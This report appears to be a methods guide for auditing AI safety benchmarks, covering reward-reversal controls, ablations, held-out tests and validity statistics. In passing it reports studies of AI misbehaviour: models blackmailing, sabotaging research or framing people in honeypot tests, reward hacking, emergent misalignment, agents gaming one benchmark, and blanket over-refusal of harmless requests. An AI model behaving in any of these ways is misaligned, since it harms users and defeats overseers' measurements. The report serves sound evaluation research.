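Reversing and randomising preferences can have different effects on two scores from the same training runs. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, trained Qwen and Llama models on answers that people wrote and voted on in online forums. In the baseline, all answers to a question had equal weight. In other runs, the researchers gave more weight to popular answers, gave more weight to unpopular answers, or randomly shuffled the unequal weights among the answers.

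They predicted that any unequal weighting would move a model away from the way people actually write. If answer i has weight q, the distance from equal weights is

distance = −(1/K) × sum of log(K × q)

The distance does not depend on which answer has which weight. With two answers, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a distance of 0.22 whichever answer gets the 0.8. On held-out forum answers, every arrangement of the researchers' weights gave a distance of 0.453. The gain in popularity was 0.818 with the true arrangement, −0.719 with the reverse order, and between −0.033 and 0.041 with ten random arrangements.

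Training produced the same pattern. All 40 runs with randomly reassigned weights fitted new human answers less well than the equal-weight runs, as did the runs that favoured popular or unpopular answers. But the true weights improved the models' fit to people's preferences more than any random reassignment did. The gain in preference fit therefore came from the content of the votes, whereas unequal weighting of any kind explains the loss of human-likeness. An auditor should apply the controls to every score that supports a claim, because the result may differ between scores.

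### Reading the three runs together

The intended, random and negated runs are most informative when read together. In the table, "up", "flat" and "down" describe the change in safety score from the starting model, and "flat" means any change within the limit set in advance.

| Intended | Random | Negated | Likely explanation | What to run next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Flat | Down | The score depends on what the reward favours | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
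| Up | Up | Up | Training of any kind raises the score, or the test is faulty | Constant policies and newly written items |
| Up | Flat | Up | Any consistent signal is enough | A consistent reward unrelated to safety |
| Up | Up | Down | Training and the reward both contribute | More seeds, with all four scores reported |

Before interpreting a pattern, the auditor should check that each model learned what its reward favoured. Under GRPO, a negated reward has no effect on a prompt that the model always refuses, because every response gets the same reward. A flat result may then mean only that the run never produced harmful responses to reward. The training reward log will show this.

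The best result for the developers is a score that rises with the original labels, stays flat with shuffled labels, and falls with negated labels. The entropy reward that Shen and colleagues tested on jailbreaks produced this pattern. It supports the claim that the reward caused the gain, but not the claim that the model learned to recognise harm, because a reward for refusing every request could produce the same pattern.

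If all three scores rise, the quickest way to find out why is to read the negated model's responses. If the model gives clear harmful instructions and the scorer marks them as safe, the scorer is probably faulty. If the responses are nonsense, training has probably damaged the model, and the benchmark is counting that failure as safety. If the model refuses more often even though the negated reward favors helping, something else in training is probably strengthening refusals. Testing the model on newly written requests can show whether it also refuses more outside the benchmark.

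If the score rises under the intended and negated rewards but stays flat under random rewards, the flat result does not show that the intended reward works. Random rewards push a model in changing directions, while intended and negated rewards each push it steadily in one. Steady pressure of either kind might make responses shorter or more confident, which might raise the score. To test this, the auditor can reward something consistent but irrelevant, such as responses with an even number of words. If the score rises again, the developers' choice of reward explains little of the improvement.

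Scores may rise with the intended and random rewards but fall with the negated one. On the invented benchmark from the start of this report, the model scored 62 before training, 81 with the intended reward and 78 with a random one. Suppose it scores 50 with the negated reward. The intended run is then 31 points above the negated run but only 3 above the random run. The other 28 points are the harm the negated reward did relative to the random one. If the intended and negated rewards had equal and opposite effects relative to the random reward, the negated run would have scored 75. The effects will often be unequal, because a model that already refuses most harmful requests has more room to get worse than to improve.

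If the safety benchmark score rises in the intended run but falls in both the random and negated runs, ordinary training may be damaging safety while the intended reward more than offsets the damage.

### Damage from negated rewards

A low score after negated training may reflect general damage instead of a learned preference for harmful responses. Shen and colleagues' negated reward also lowered the mathematics scores of both their models. Damage can lower or raise a safety score, depending on the benchmark, because a damaged model may mislabel safe and unsafe requests and score worse, or write useless answers to harmful requests and appear safer. The negated run therefore needs a test of general ability alongside the safety score.

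Some of the damage from negating a reward comes from negating too much of it. If the reward combines safety with helpfulness and correct formatting, reversing the total also rewards unhelpful and badly formatted responses. The auditor should reverse only the safety part. Some training programs also include in the reward a penalty for departing from the starting model, and reversing that penalty would reward the model for drifting as far as possible. Many of the preferred responses in Anthropic's harmlessness data were simply failed answers, so swapping those preference pairs could reward competence along with harm.

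A gentler alternative is to flip a growing share of the labels. In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) flipped up to 40% of the preferences in a safety dataset and tested the trained models on clean data. Ordinary DPO performed markedly worse as the share rose, as one would expect if the labels mattered. A method that also used a separate, previously trained reward model held up best. If such a method performed equally well however many labels were flipped, that would show that it could get its information elsewhere, but not that safety labels in general are unimportant.

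Random flips are also a poor imitation of real labelling mistakes. *ABC-Align* (2026) flipped 5%, 10% or 20% of preferences evenly, but when it tested a real teacher model, the model's disagreements with people were concentrated on the style of the responses. A model can average out random errors more easily than errors that are all biased in the same direction. Replacing labels with those of a stronger model also differs from flipping them at random. When *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) did this while trying to train a model to stop exploiting flaws in its reward, the training became less effective.

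Flipping up to half the labels avoids deliberately training a model to prefer harm, but it cannot fully replace the negated run. As the share of flipped labels approaches 50%, the labels become inconsistent as well as uninformative about safety, so a falling score could mean either that the safety labels matter or that any consistent signal would raise the score. Training on the irrelevant reward can distinguish these explanations without deliberately making a model harmful.

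If the negated run is still necessary, the team should plan for it to succeed and produce a model that tends to give harmful help. The team should use the smallest model that can answer the audit's question, train on requests whose answers would do little damage if they leaked, and keep the model away from the internet and from tools that can act on other systems. Only the people running the audit should have access to the saved versions of the model, and they should delete those versions after recording the scores and responses they need.

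## Changing one part of the training or the test at a time

Random and negated rewards can show that a safety gain depends on the reward, but not which part of the training mattered or whether the model will behave the same way in situations the benchmark leaves out. Researchers study both questions with ablation, which means removing or replacing one component and keeping the rest fixed. Shuffling labels and dropping test items that contain shortcuts are both ablations, and auditors can change other parts of an experiment in the same way.

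| Part to change | What to keep fixed | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the training responses | Prompts, amount of data, settings | Whether the result depends on what the responses say |
| Starting model | Data, reward, settings | Whether the result depends on earlier training |
| Prompt format | Model and requests | Whether formatting alone changes the measurement |
| Test situation | Trained model and scorer | Which rule the model's behaviour follows |

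### Moving the coin

A well-known example of changing one part of the test comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents became good at reaching it, but they could have learned either to get the coin or to go right, because both objectives led to the same actions and reward in those levels. When the researchers placed the coin at random in new levels, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

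An agent that only goes right will still run into some coins, so the success rate in the new levels needs its own baseline. Langosco and colleagues estimated one by making the coin invisible. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 points is much weaker evidence that the agent had partly learned to seek coins than the 59% might seem on its own, and it could have come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

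Moving the coin ruled out one objective but left others possible, such as reaching the wall at the end of the level. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, so an auditor who looked only at the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

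More varied training made goal misgeneralization, the researchers' term for competent pursuit of the wrong goal, much rarer, even when only 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. A maze task needed more variation, because agents kept heading for the corner where the reward had usually been until its location in training varied over quite a large region.

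### Test cases where rival objectives disagree

CoinRun suggests that a safety benchmark must include cases in which the objectives that would explain a high score lead to different actions. An auditor can check this by listing those objectives and writing down the actions each would lead to. Here are three possible explanations for a high refusal rate.

| Request | Decline harmful requests | Refuse alarming words | Refuse everything |
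|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with an alarming word | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Harmful, without one | Refuse | Answer | Refuse |
| Harmless, with an alarming word | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |
| Harmless, without one | Answer | Answer | Refuse |

A benchmark made up of requests from the first row cannot distinguish the three, however many items it has. Requests from the second and third rows distinguish the intended objective from the rule about alarming words.

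In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a similar test for language models. The model chooses a ship for a trading run and can either follow a charter of egalitarian rules or maximise profit. The researchers first trained copies of a model on 190 million tokens of documents that described one motive or the other. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same 8,192 examples. The two motives always led to the same choice in these examples, so nobody could have told from them alone that the copies would behave differently. When the motives conflicted in the test, one copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the other chose profit 92% of the time.

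The researchers next replaced 164 of the charter copy's fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with cases in which profit took priority. The copy then followed the charter in only 13% of conflicts. In ordinary chat, though, it resembled the version trained without those examples. Both could state the charter's rules, and their answers favored following rules over making a profit about equally often. Asking a model about its principles is therefore a poor substitute for testing it in cases where following them means giving something up.

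Even a well-chosen test can miss the effect of one training stage if another stage teaches the same behaviour. In a further experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. Model copies trained with and without the charter documents followed those five almost perfectly, so the documents appeared to add nothing. On the other two rules, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another.

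### Training on cases that resemble the test

Developers can raise a safety score by training on situations like those in the benchmark. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using "honeypot" tests, fictional scenarios that give an AI a goal and an unethical way to reach it. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. After the researchers generated similar scenarios and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 responses that avoided the unethical option, the average fell only to 15%.

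The researchers then generated the training responses with extra instructions that encouraged the model to reason about ethics, and removed those instructions before training. The responses still avoided the unethical option, but more of them explained why. With the best instructions, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, so the explanations seem to have mattered as well as the actions.

However, training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it. A random-reward control would probably have missed this problem, because the content of the training data did affect the honeypot score, so the gain would have looked specific to the intended training.

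In a very different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, whereas in the honeypots the AI faces the dilemma and has to act. Training on just 3 million tokens of this advice matched the improvement from a much larger set of honeypot scenarios, and the resulting model did best on the overall misbehaviour measure in the audits. The amount of data is unlikely to explain this, because the advice dataset was smaller.

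Kutasov and colleagues also tried skipping steps in the process that produced the advice data. Without the step that revised the users' questions, misbehaviour was 2%, within the margin of error of the result for the full process. Without the step that rewrote the answers to fit Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave), it was 19%, close to the original 22%.

They also added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to chat-based safety training, without changing the users' requests. Honeypot scores then improved faster, even though the model never needed the tools. Because they made both additions at once, the result does not show how much each contributed.

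### Held-out tests

A held-out test is one that developers have not used for training or for choosing between methods. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, showed how much difference one can make. They had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten problems, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents knew the names of several benchmarks and their scores on them, but did not see the test questions. The researchers measured progress as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

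share achieved = (score after training − score before) / (best possible score − score before)

In one experiment, the agents worked to improve a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model processes. Their best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks that the agents had not used. Hiding the test questions did not prevent the agents from finding a method that worked on only one benchmark.

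The same thing happened with jailbreaks. Three teams each raised their score on a different benchmark, but the winning methods changed the average score on the unused benchmarks by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also rejected methods that refused too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the rejected methods achieved 80.1% of the possible improvement, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones, so they would have looked far better without that check.

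Working on several benchmarks together gave better results. For all ten problems, the leading method beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. Some held-out tests were more different than others from the ones the agents used. The power-seeking test used new games from the same benchmark, while the prompt injection test moved from text exchanges to agents with tools. The prompt injection test is a harder test of whether an improvement will carry over to new situations.

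Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods before further testing. Because the benchmark was then no longer an independent test, they relied on automated audits for the final check. In these audits, an AI invents new scenarios and talks with the model over several turns. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison. But the audits were run by an AI and tested for known problems, so the result does not establish how the models would behave with real users.

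### Changing the starting model and the situation

A training method can have opposite effects on similar models in different situations. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) used GRPO to train 11 chat models to satisfy simulated users. Half the users preferred short-sighted responses, such as encouragement to start smoking, and the prompts contained clues about which users these were. The paper measured how much more harmful the responses were for these users than for the others.

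When the model acted as a therapist, larger models tended to develop a smaller gap (the rank correlation between size and the gap was −0.84). The opposite held when the model gave similar advice as a general assistant (+0.81) and on political questions (+0.72). Anyone who had tested only the therapist role would have concluded that size protects against this kind of harm.

To separate the effect of size from that of earlier training, Eshuijs and colleagues repeated the therapist experiment with two base models of about 7 billion parameters, which had learned to predict text but had not been through chat training. Both models developed large gaps, while chat models of that size showed little or no harmful exploitation, so size alone cannot explain the protection. The researchers credit safety training, but chat training also teaches models to follow instructions and hold conversations. A narrower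 ablation would compare two chat models whose training differed only in the safety examples.

### Bad results that any training might produce

The opposite mistake is to blame harmful behaviour on particular training data when almost any training would have caused it. In 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment, and others soon reported it after training on many other kinds of data.

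*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (Bostock, 2025) tests how strange the training data can be and still make a model misaligned. Bostock fine-tuned a small OpenAI model on 200 harmless question-and-answer pairs in which the answers mentioned excrement. For example, the answer to a question about what a person might find on a pavement was "Dog poo". He then asked the model eight unrelated questions 200 times each. Harmful responses were rare but much more common than before fine-tuning, and included advice to mix household cleaning products.

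This comparison with the untrained model could not separate the effect of the answers from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the original discovery, pointed out that fine-tuning on harmless data can produce 1% to 2% misaligned answers on these questions. He suggested fine-tuning on similar questions with ordinary answers. Bostock ran this control and found less harm, so the content of the answers seemed to matter.

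The control also differed in its training loss, which is higher when the model finds the training answers less predictable. Bostock found that the loss fell from about 6 to 1 for the excrement answers and from about 3 to 1 for the ordinary ones, so the model trained on the excrement answers probably changed more. A follow-up, *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, reworded the answers in mystical language about universal awareness. The loss started even higher, at about 7, but the model became less misaligned than Bostock's. This suggests that unpredictable answers alone are not enough to produce the full effect, although both experiments were small.

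Other ablations narrow down the cause. In the original study, training on secure code did not cause misalignment, and neither did training on insecure code that the user requested for educational purposes. The second result is especially useful because the stated purpose changed while the code remained insecure. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* tested whether the effect came from LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Training all the parameters still made up to 36% of one model's responses misaligned, so the effect does not require LoRA.

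Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduced a benchmark that routinely includes matched controls. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with harmless answers, using the same settings and random seed. Misalignment hardly rose in the controls, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning in general can explain most of the increase in the models trained on the original datasets.

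The researchers also removed test questions on the same subject as the training data. For example, a model trained on insecure code was not tested on requests for malware, because writing malware would be close to what the training had taught. They measured the increase in each kind of misaligned behaviour as a share of the largest increase possible. An increase from 10% to 55% would count as 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.50. The average ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B.

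The result for Qwen is hard to interpret because the training may have had little effect. When Domingues and colleagues trained Qwen to hallucinate, hallucination did not increase on subjects outside the training data, while Ministral's rose by 0.995 of the possible amount. This check used only 23 questions, but the difference is large. The researchers suggest that their LoRA settings left much of Qwen's unusual architecture unchanged, so its low score is weak evidence that the model resists emergent misalignment. They also trained each combination only once, so the benchmark's margins of error don't include variation between training runs.

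### Matching the prompt format

Prompt format can differ between two models without anyone intending it. Chat models usually receive requests inside a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, while base models usually receive plain text. A comparison between them then measures the effects of both training and formatting.

Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, studied this problem in three pairs of base and chat models by subtracting the base model's internal activity from the chat model's for each request. The effective rank of these differences is the number of independent directions needed to account for 95% of their variation, and a higher number suggests a more complex change. Giving both models the same template reduced the effective rank by a factor of 3.9 for Llama (from about 46 to 12), 2.2 for Qwen and 2.0 for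 Gemma.

These figures describe internal activity, so templates may not inflate safety scores by the same factors. The precaution still applies to benchmarks, because changing only the prompt raised an untrained Qwen model's mathematics score by 19.4 points in *Spurious Rewards*.

Nakamura wanted to find the "refusal direction", a pattern of activity that earlier researchers had linked to refusing harmful requests. Even with the template matched, its similarity to the main direction of change was only 0.18 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the change also appeared on harmless requests. Subtracting the average change on those requests raised the similarity to between 0.50 and 0.86.

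This method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in the group of interest with the change in a control group. Auditors can apply it to refusal rates. In this invented example, both models receive every request in the same format.

| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refuses harmful requests | 40% | 75% | +35 points |
| Refuses harmless requests | 10% | 25% | +15 points |

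(75 − 40) − (25 − 10) = 20 points

The model refused more of both the harmful and the harmless requests, but its refusal rate rose by 20 percentage points more for the harmful ones. Attributing those 20 points to better recognition of harm assumes that a general increase in caution would have raised both rates equally. That assumption can fail when the rates start far apart. Under the signal detection model described earlier, a lower threshold for refusing could raise refusals of harmful requests from 50% to 84% and of harmless ones from 2% to 15%. The difference-in-differences would then be 21 points, even though the model was no better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Auditors should therefore also calculate d′.

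### When components interact

Changing one component at a time can give misleading results when its effect depends on another component. Suppose developers add safety examples and a new reward, and the safety score rises from 60 to 80. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| Components used | Score if either is enough | Score if both are needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither | 60 | 60 |
| Safety examples only | 80 | 60 |
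| New reward only | 80 | 60 |
| Both | 80 | 80 |

Suppose two components together raise a score from 60 to 80. If either one alone is enough to produce the full gain, removing one at a time leaves the score at 80, and both look useless. If both are needed, removing either one lowers the score by 20 points. Adding the two losses would then attribute 40 points to the components, twice the actual gain.

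Running all four combinations makes it possible to calculate the interaction, a difference-in-differences equal to the effect of the safety examples with the new reward minus their effect without it. The interaction is −20 points in the first case and +20 in the second. Testing every combination of five components would require 32 combinations, or 96 runs with three seeds each. A smaller design removes each component from the full set and adds each one to the bare starting version. Including those two versions, five components need 12 combinations. This design can miss more complicated interactions, but it would detect both cases in the table.

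Baines and colleagues found that the effect of training a model on documents about the charter depended on the training that followed. With ordinary fine-tuning, the documents increased one model's tendency to follow the charter by 34%. With reinforcement learning without written reasoning instead, the increase was only 8%. An estimate of the documents' effect therefore applies only to the later training used in the experiment.

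The order of changes matters too. To find out why larger models did better as therapists than as general assistants, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the assistant environment in three steps. They first told the model it was a therapist, then added descriptions of the users' vulnerabilities, and finally removed differences in the users' writing styles. The first step eliminated the link between larger size and greater harm, the second had an unreliable effect, and the third brought the results close to those for the original therapist. They conclude that the therapist role and the matched writing styles were both necessary. But each step kept the earlier changes, so they never tested matched styles without the therapist role, and that role may not have been needed once the styles matched.

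An ablation by Chen and colleagues leaves a similar gap. They limited what the AI agents could change as the agents tried to make a small model less sycophantic (less likely to agree with whatever a user believes).

| What the agents could use | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---:|
| Any method and any permitted data | 26.4% |
| Fine-tuning plus self-distillation, with free choice of data | 18.7% |
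| Fine-tuning only, with public data | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuning only, with free choice of data | 4.5% |

Self-distillation trains the model to match the outputs of another version of itself. Adding it raised the best result from 4.5% to 18.7%, so the researchers concluded that the training objective mattered more than the data. However, they compared the two data rules only under ordinary fine-tuning. Better data might have made a larger difference with self-distillation, but testing that would require a run with self-distillation and public data only. They also ran each condition only once, so the 1.5-point advantage for public data could easily be chance.

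## Comparing the score with capability and with other safety scores

The checks so far examine one benchmark or one training run at a time. An auditor can also run many models on the benchmark and on other tests, then compare the rankings. If two tests of refusal rank the models very differently, at least one may be measuring something other than refusal. If a safety benchmark ranks them almost exactly as a knowledge test does, developers could raise their scores on it just by building more capable models.

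### Convergent and discriminant evidence

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) sets out the theory behind both comparisons. Convergent evidence is agreement between different ways of measuring the same attribute. Discriminant evidence is a weak relationship between a test and measures of other attributes. The paper's classic example of failure is a social intelligence test from the 1930s. Three parts of the test correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. They correlated 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of a test of general mental alertness, so there was little reason to treat social intelligence as a separate attribute.

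A score also depends on the method of testing, such as a questionnaire or ratings by colleagues, and two tests may agree simply because they share a method. Campbell and Fiske therefore asked researchers to measure at least two attributes by at least two methods and to put all the correlations in one table. The invented example below measures refusal and knowledge, each with a multiple-choice test and a written test graded by a language model. The values in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well each test agrees with a repeat of itself.

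| | Refusal, multiple choice | Knowledge, multiple choice | Refusal, written | Knowledge, written |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Refusal, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.70 | (0.95) | | |
| Refusal, written | 0.35 | 0.10 | (0.90) | |
| Knowledge, written | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.15 | (0.90) |

The two knowledge tests correlate at 0.80, more than either does with any refusal test, which is evidence that they measure the same thing and that it differs from what the refusal tests measure. The two refusal tests correlate at only 0.35. The multiple-choice refusal test correlates more strongly with both knowledge tests (0.70 with the multiple-choice one and 0.45 with the other), so it probably measures knowledge more than refusal. The higher correlation between the two multiple-choice tests suggests that skill with that format also contributes to the score.

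The written refusal test clearly measures something other than knowledge, but the table doesn't establish that it measures refusal. Establishing that would require its scores to agree with those from a good refusal test that uses another method, such as recording what an agent does.

When two tests of one attribute give conflicting results, Campbell and Fiske suggest three possibilities: neither test measures it, only one does, or the attribute is not a single thing. They also warn that correlations shrink when the people taking the tests are too alike. Correlations between safety scores shrink for the same reason when nearly every model refuses nearly every request.

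### Safety scores that track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of whether safety benchmarks track general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and put the benchmarks on a common scale. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores on which the models differed most. This sum, the capability score, captured about 71% of the variation between models.

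The researchers calculated a Spearman correlation between each safety benchmark and the capability score. It compares only how the two scores rank the models, and ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
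| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attacks | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Acting ethically in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

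The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the first three safety benchmarks in the table are hard to tell apart from capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability and training compute. They warned of "safetywashing", in which developers present a general gain in capability as progress on safety.

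A benchmark's stated purpose poorly predicted its correlation with capability. ANLI, a set of sentence pairs chosen to fool older models, and jailbreak tests both measure robustness to adversaries. ANLI's correlation was 0.82, while the three jailbreak tests had correlations between −0.28 and −0.43.

Later studies also found that knowing the right answer and behaving well can relate very differently to capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that, across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with factual accuracy but −0.60 with honesty under pressure to lie. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents tend to act unsafely, the correlation between general quality and safety was only about 0.10.

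### What about 20 models can show

Wang and colleagues, who found that always answering "unsafe" earns a high F1 on R-Judge, also measured how the benchmark's scores correlate with capability across 20 models from 2024 and 2025. Balanced accuracy correlated 0.71 with MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 0.49 with GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Specificity, which is measured only on the harmless traces, correlated just 0.16 with MMLU. Whether R-Judge tracks capability therefore depends on which of its scores a developer reports.

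Small groups of models can produce strong correlations that disappear when more models are added. Among the first seven models, those with higher specificity on R-Judge tended to be less safe on AgentHarm (correlation −0.64), which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Among random groups of seven drawn from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

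A standard approximation would have shown that the correlation of −0.64 across seven models was imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −0.94 to 0.22. Even with 20 models, a correlation of 0.50 has an interval from about 0.07 to 0.77. Both calculations assume that the models are independent, but models from one developer often share data and training methods. The 18-model estimate ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 when one developer at a time was left out.

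Two safety tests may also agree only because capable models do better on both. A partial rank correlation adjusts for this. Wang and colleagues ranked the models on each safety test and on capability, which they measured by combining MMLU and GPQA. They used the capability ranks to predict the ranks on each safety test, then correlated the errors of the two sets of predictions. If the errors agree, models that are safer than their capability would suggest on one test are also safer than expected on the other. With x and y for the safety ranks and z for the capability ranks, the result is close to:

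partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²)]

If two safety tests correlate at 0.60 and each correlates at 0.70 with capability, their partial correlation controlling for capability is (0.60 − 0.49) / 0.51 = 0.22. Capability therefore accounts for most of their agreement.

After this adjustment, AgentHarm scores still correlated 0.72 across 19 models with scores on a separate test of harmful compliance, which put forbidden requests inside three jailbreak templates and used a different scorer. This is evidence that both tests measure willingness to comply with harmful requests. AgentHarm scores were also almost uncorrelated with refusals of harmless XSTest requests (−0.01 across 17 models), which counts against the explanation that some models simply refuse more requests of every kind.

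The size of the agreement is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Two models are also missing because they had no usable AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the interval would have included zero.

The same study found no significant relationship between three safety benchmarks and success on customer-service tasks after adjusting for capability. This is weak discriminant evidence because, with 18 models, a true correlation would have to be about 0.62 to have an 80% chance of being detected, so the study could have missed quite strong relationships. It also adjusted only for what MMLU and GPQA measure, and neither tests an agent's skill with tools.

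### Benchmarks that share a label or a format

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. They dropped eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and compared how the models ranked on the other 48.

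Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked the models similarly. Benchmarks for refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection often did not, and some pairs had correlations near or below zero. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also reports low agreement among four agent benchmarks across 12 models. One reason it suggests is that even a model that firmly refuses a user's harmful request may obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

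Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did. They sorted benchmarks into multiple choice, written answers that must match a key, and written answers that a language model judges. The effect of a shared format was about twice that of a shared concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they distinguished only between judged and other benchmarks, a shared concept no longer predicted greater similarity. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of the judged refusal tests, much as in the invented table.

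Their clearest example of a mislabelled score is accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just reason badly. The correlation between BBQ accuracy and reasoning benchmarks was on average 0.15 higher than the correlation between BBQ accuracy and other bias benchmarks (interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new model.

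Weak agreement does not prove that the other safety benchmarks are bad. Desai and colleagues assigned the labels themselves, and a word such as "bias" may cover several attributes that need not correlate. They also did not adjust for general ability, which may account for some of the similarity between capability benchmarks.

Strong agreement between safety scores can also mislead. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared 134 models on eight benchmarks. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. But both correlated negatively (between −0.67 and −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which gives higher scores to models that answer harmless requests. The two refusal tests may therefore agree largely because they measure a general readiness to refuse rather than an ability to recognise harm.

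The study grouped the eight benchmarks into three factors: refusal strictness, truthfulness and "contextual harm". AdvBench and Health-ORSC define the third factor and are the only two benchmarks scored by searching for set phrases, so that factor may partly reflect the scoring method. Campbell and Fiske's table can expose this kind of confusion.

### Whether "harmful refusal" is one attribute

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (October 2026) asked whether a single tendency to decline harmful requests could explain the results within one benchmark. They started from Borsboom and colleagues' requirement that an attribute must exist before a test can measure it. Their data came from HELM Safety, a public collection of safety results hosted at Stanford. Three of its four refusal datasets were nearly useless for this because models passed 92% to 94% of the items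 on average. On the fourth, HarmBench, they passed 67%.

The researchers used item response theory, which estimates the abilities of models and the properties of test items together, from the pattern of passes and failures. In a common version, the probability that a model passes an item is

P(pass) = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability and gives 50% when ability equals difficulty. If harmful refusal is one attribute, a single θ for each model should predict its responses about as well as several would.

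Stewart and colleagues took 81 models' responses to 398 items, hid a fifth of them, and tried to predict the hidden ones. They measured the errors by log-loss, which is lower for better predictions and penalises confident mistakes heavily.

| Abilities estimated for each model | Log-loss |
|---|---:|
| One (best version) | 0.322 |
| Three: direct requests, requests with a longer context, and copyrighted text | 0.258 |
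| Seven: one for each subject, such as cybercrime | 0.255 |

A single ability did not fully explain the results, and the copyright items differed most from the rest. Ability on them correlated 0.45 and 0.60 with the other two abilities, which correlated 0.79 with each other. This makes sense because a model can reproduce a protected text only if it memorised the text during training.

The researchers then removed the copyright items. Separate abilities for direct and contextual requests still predicted better than one ability, with a log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293. This result is less secure because the one-ability formula they used here had performed badly on the full data, scoring 0.470 against 0.330 for a simpler formula. A better one-ability formula might close some of the gap.

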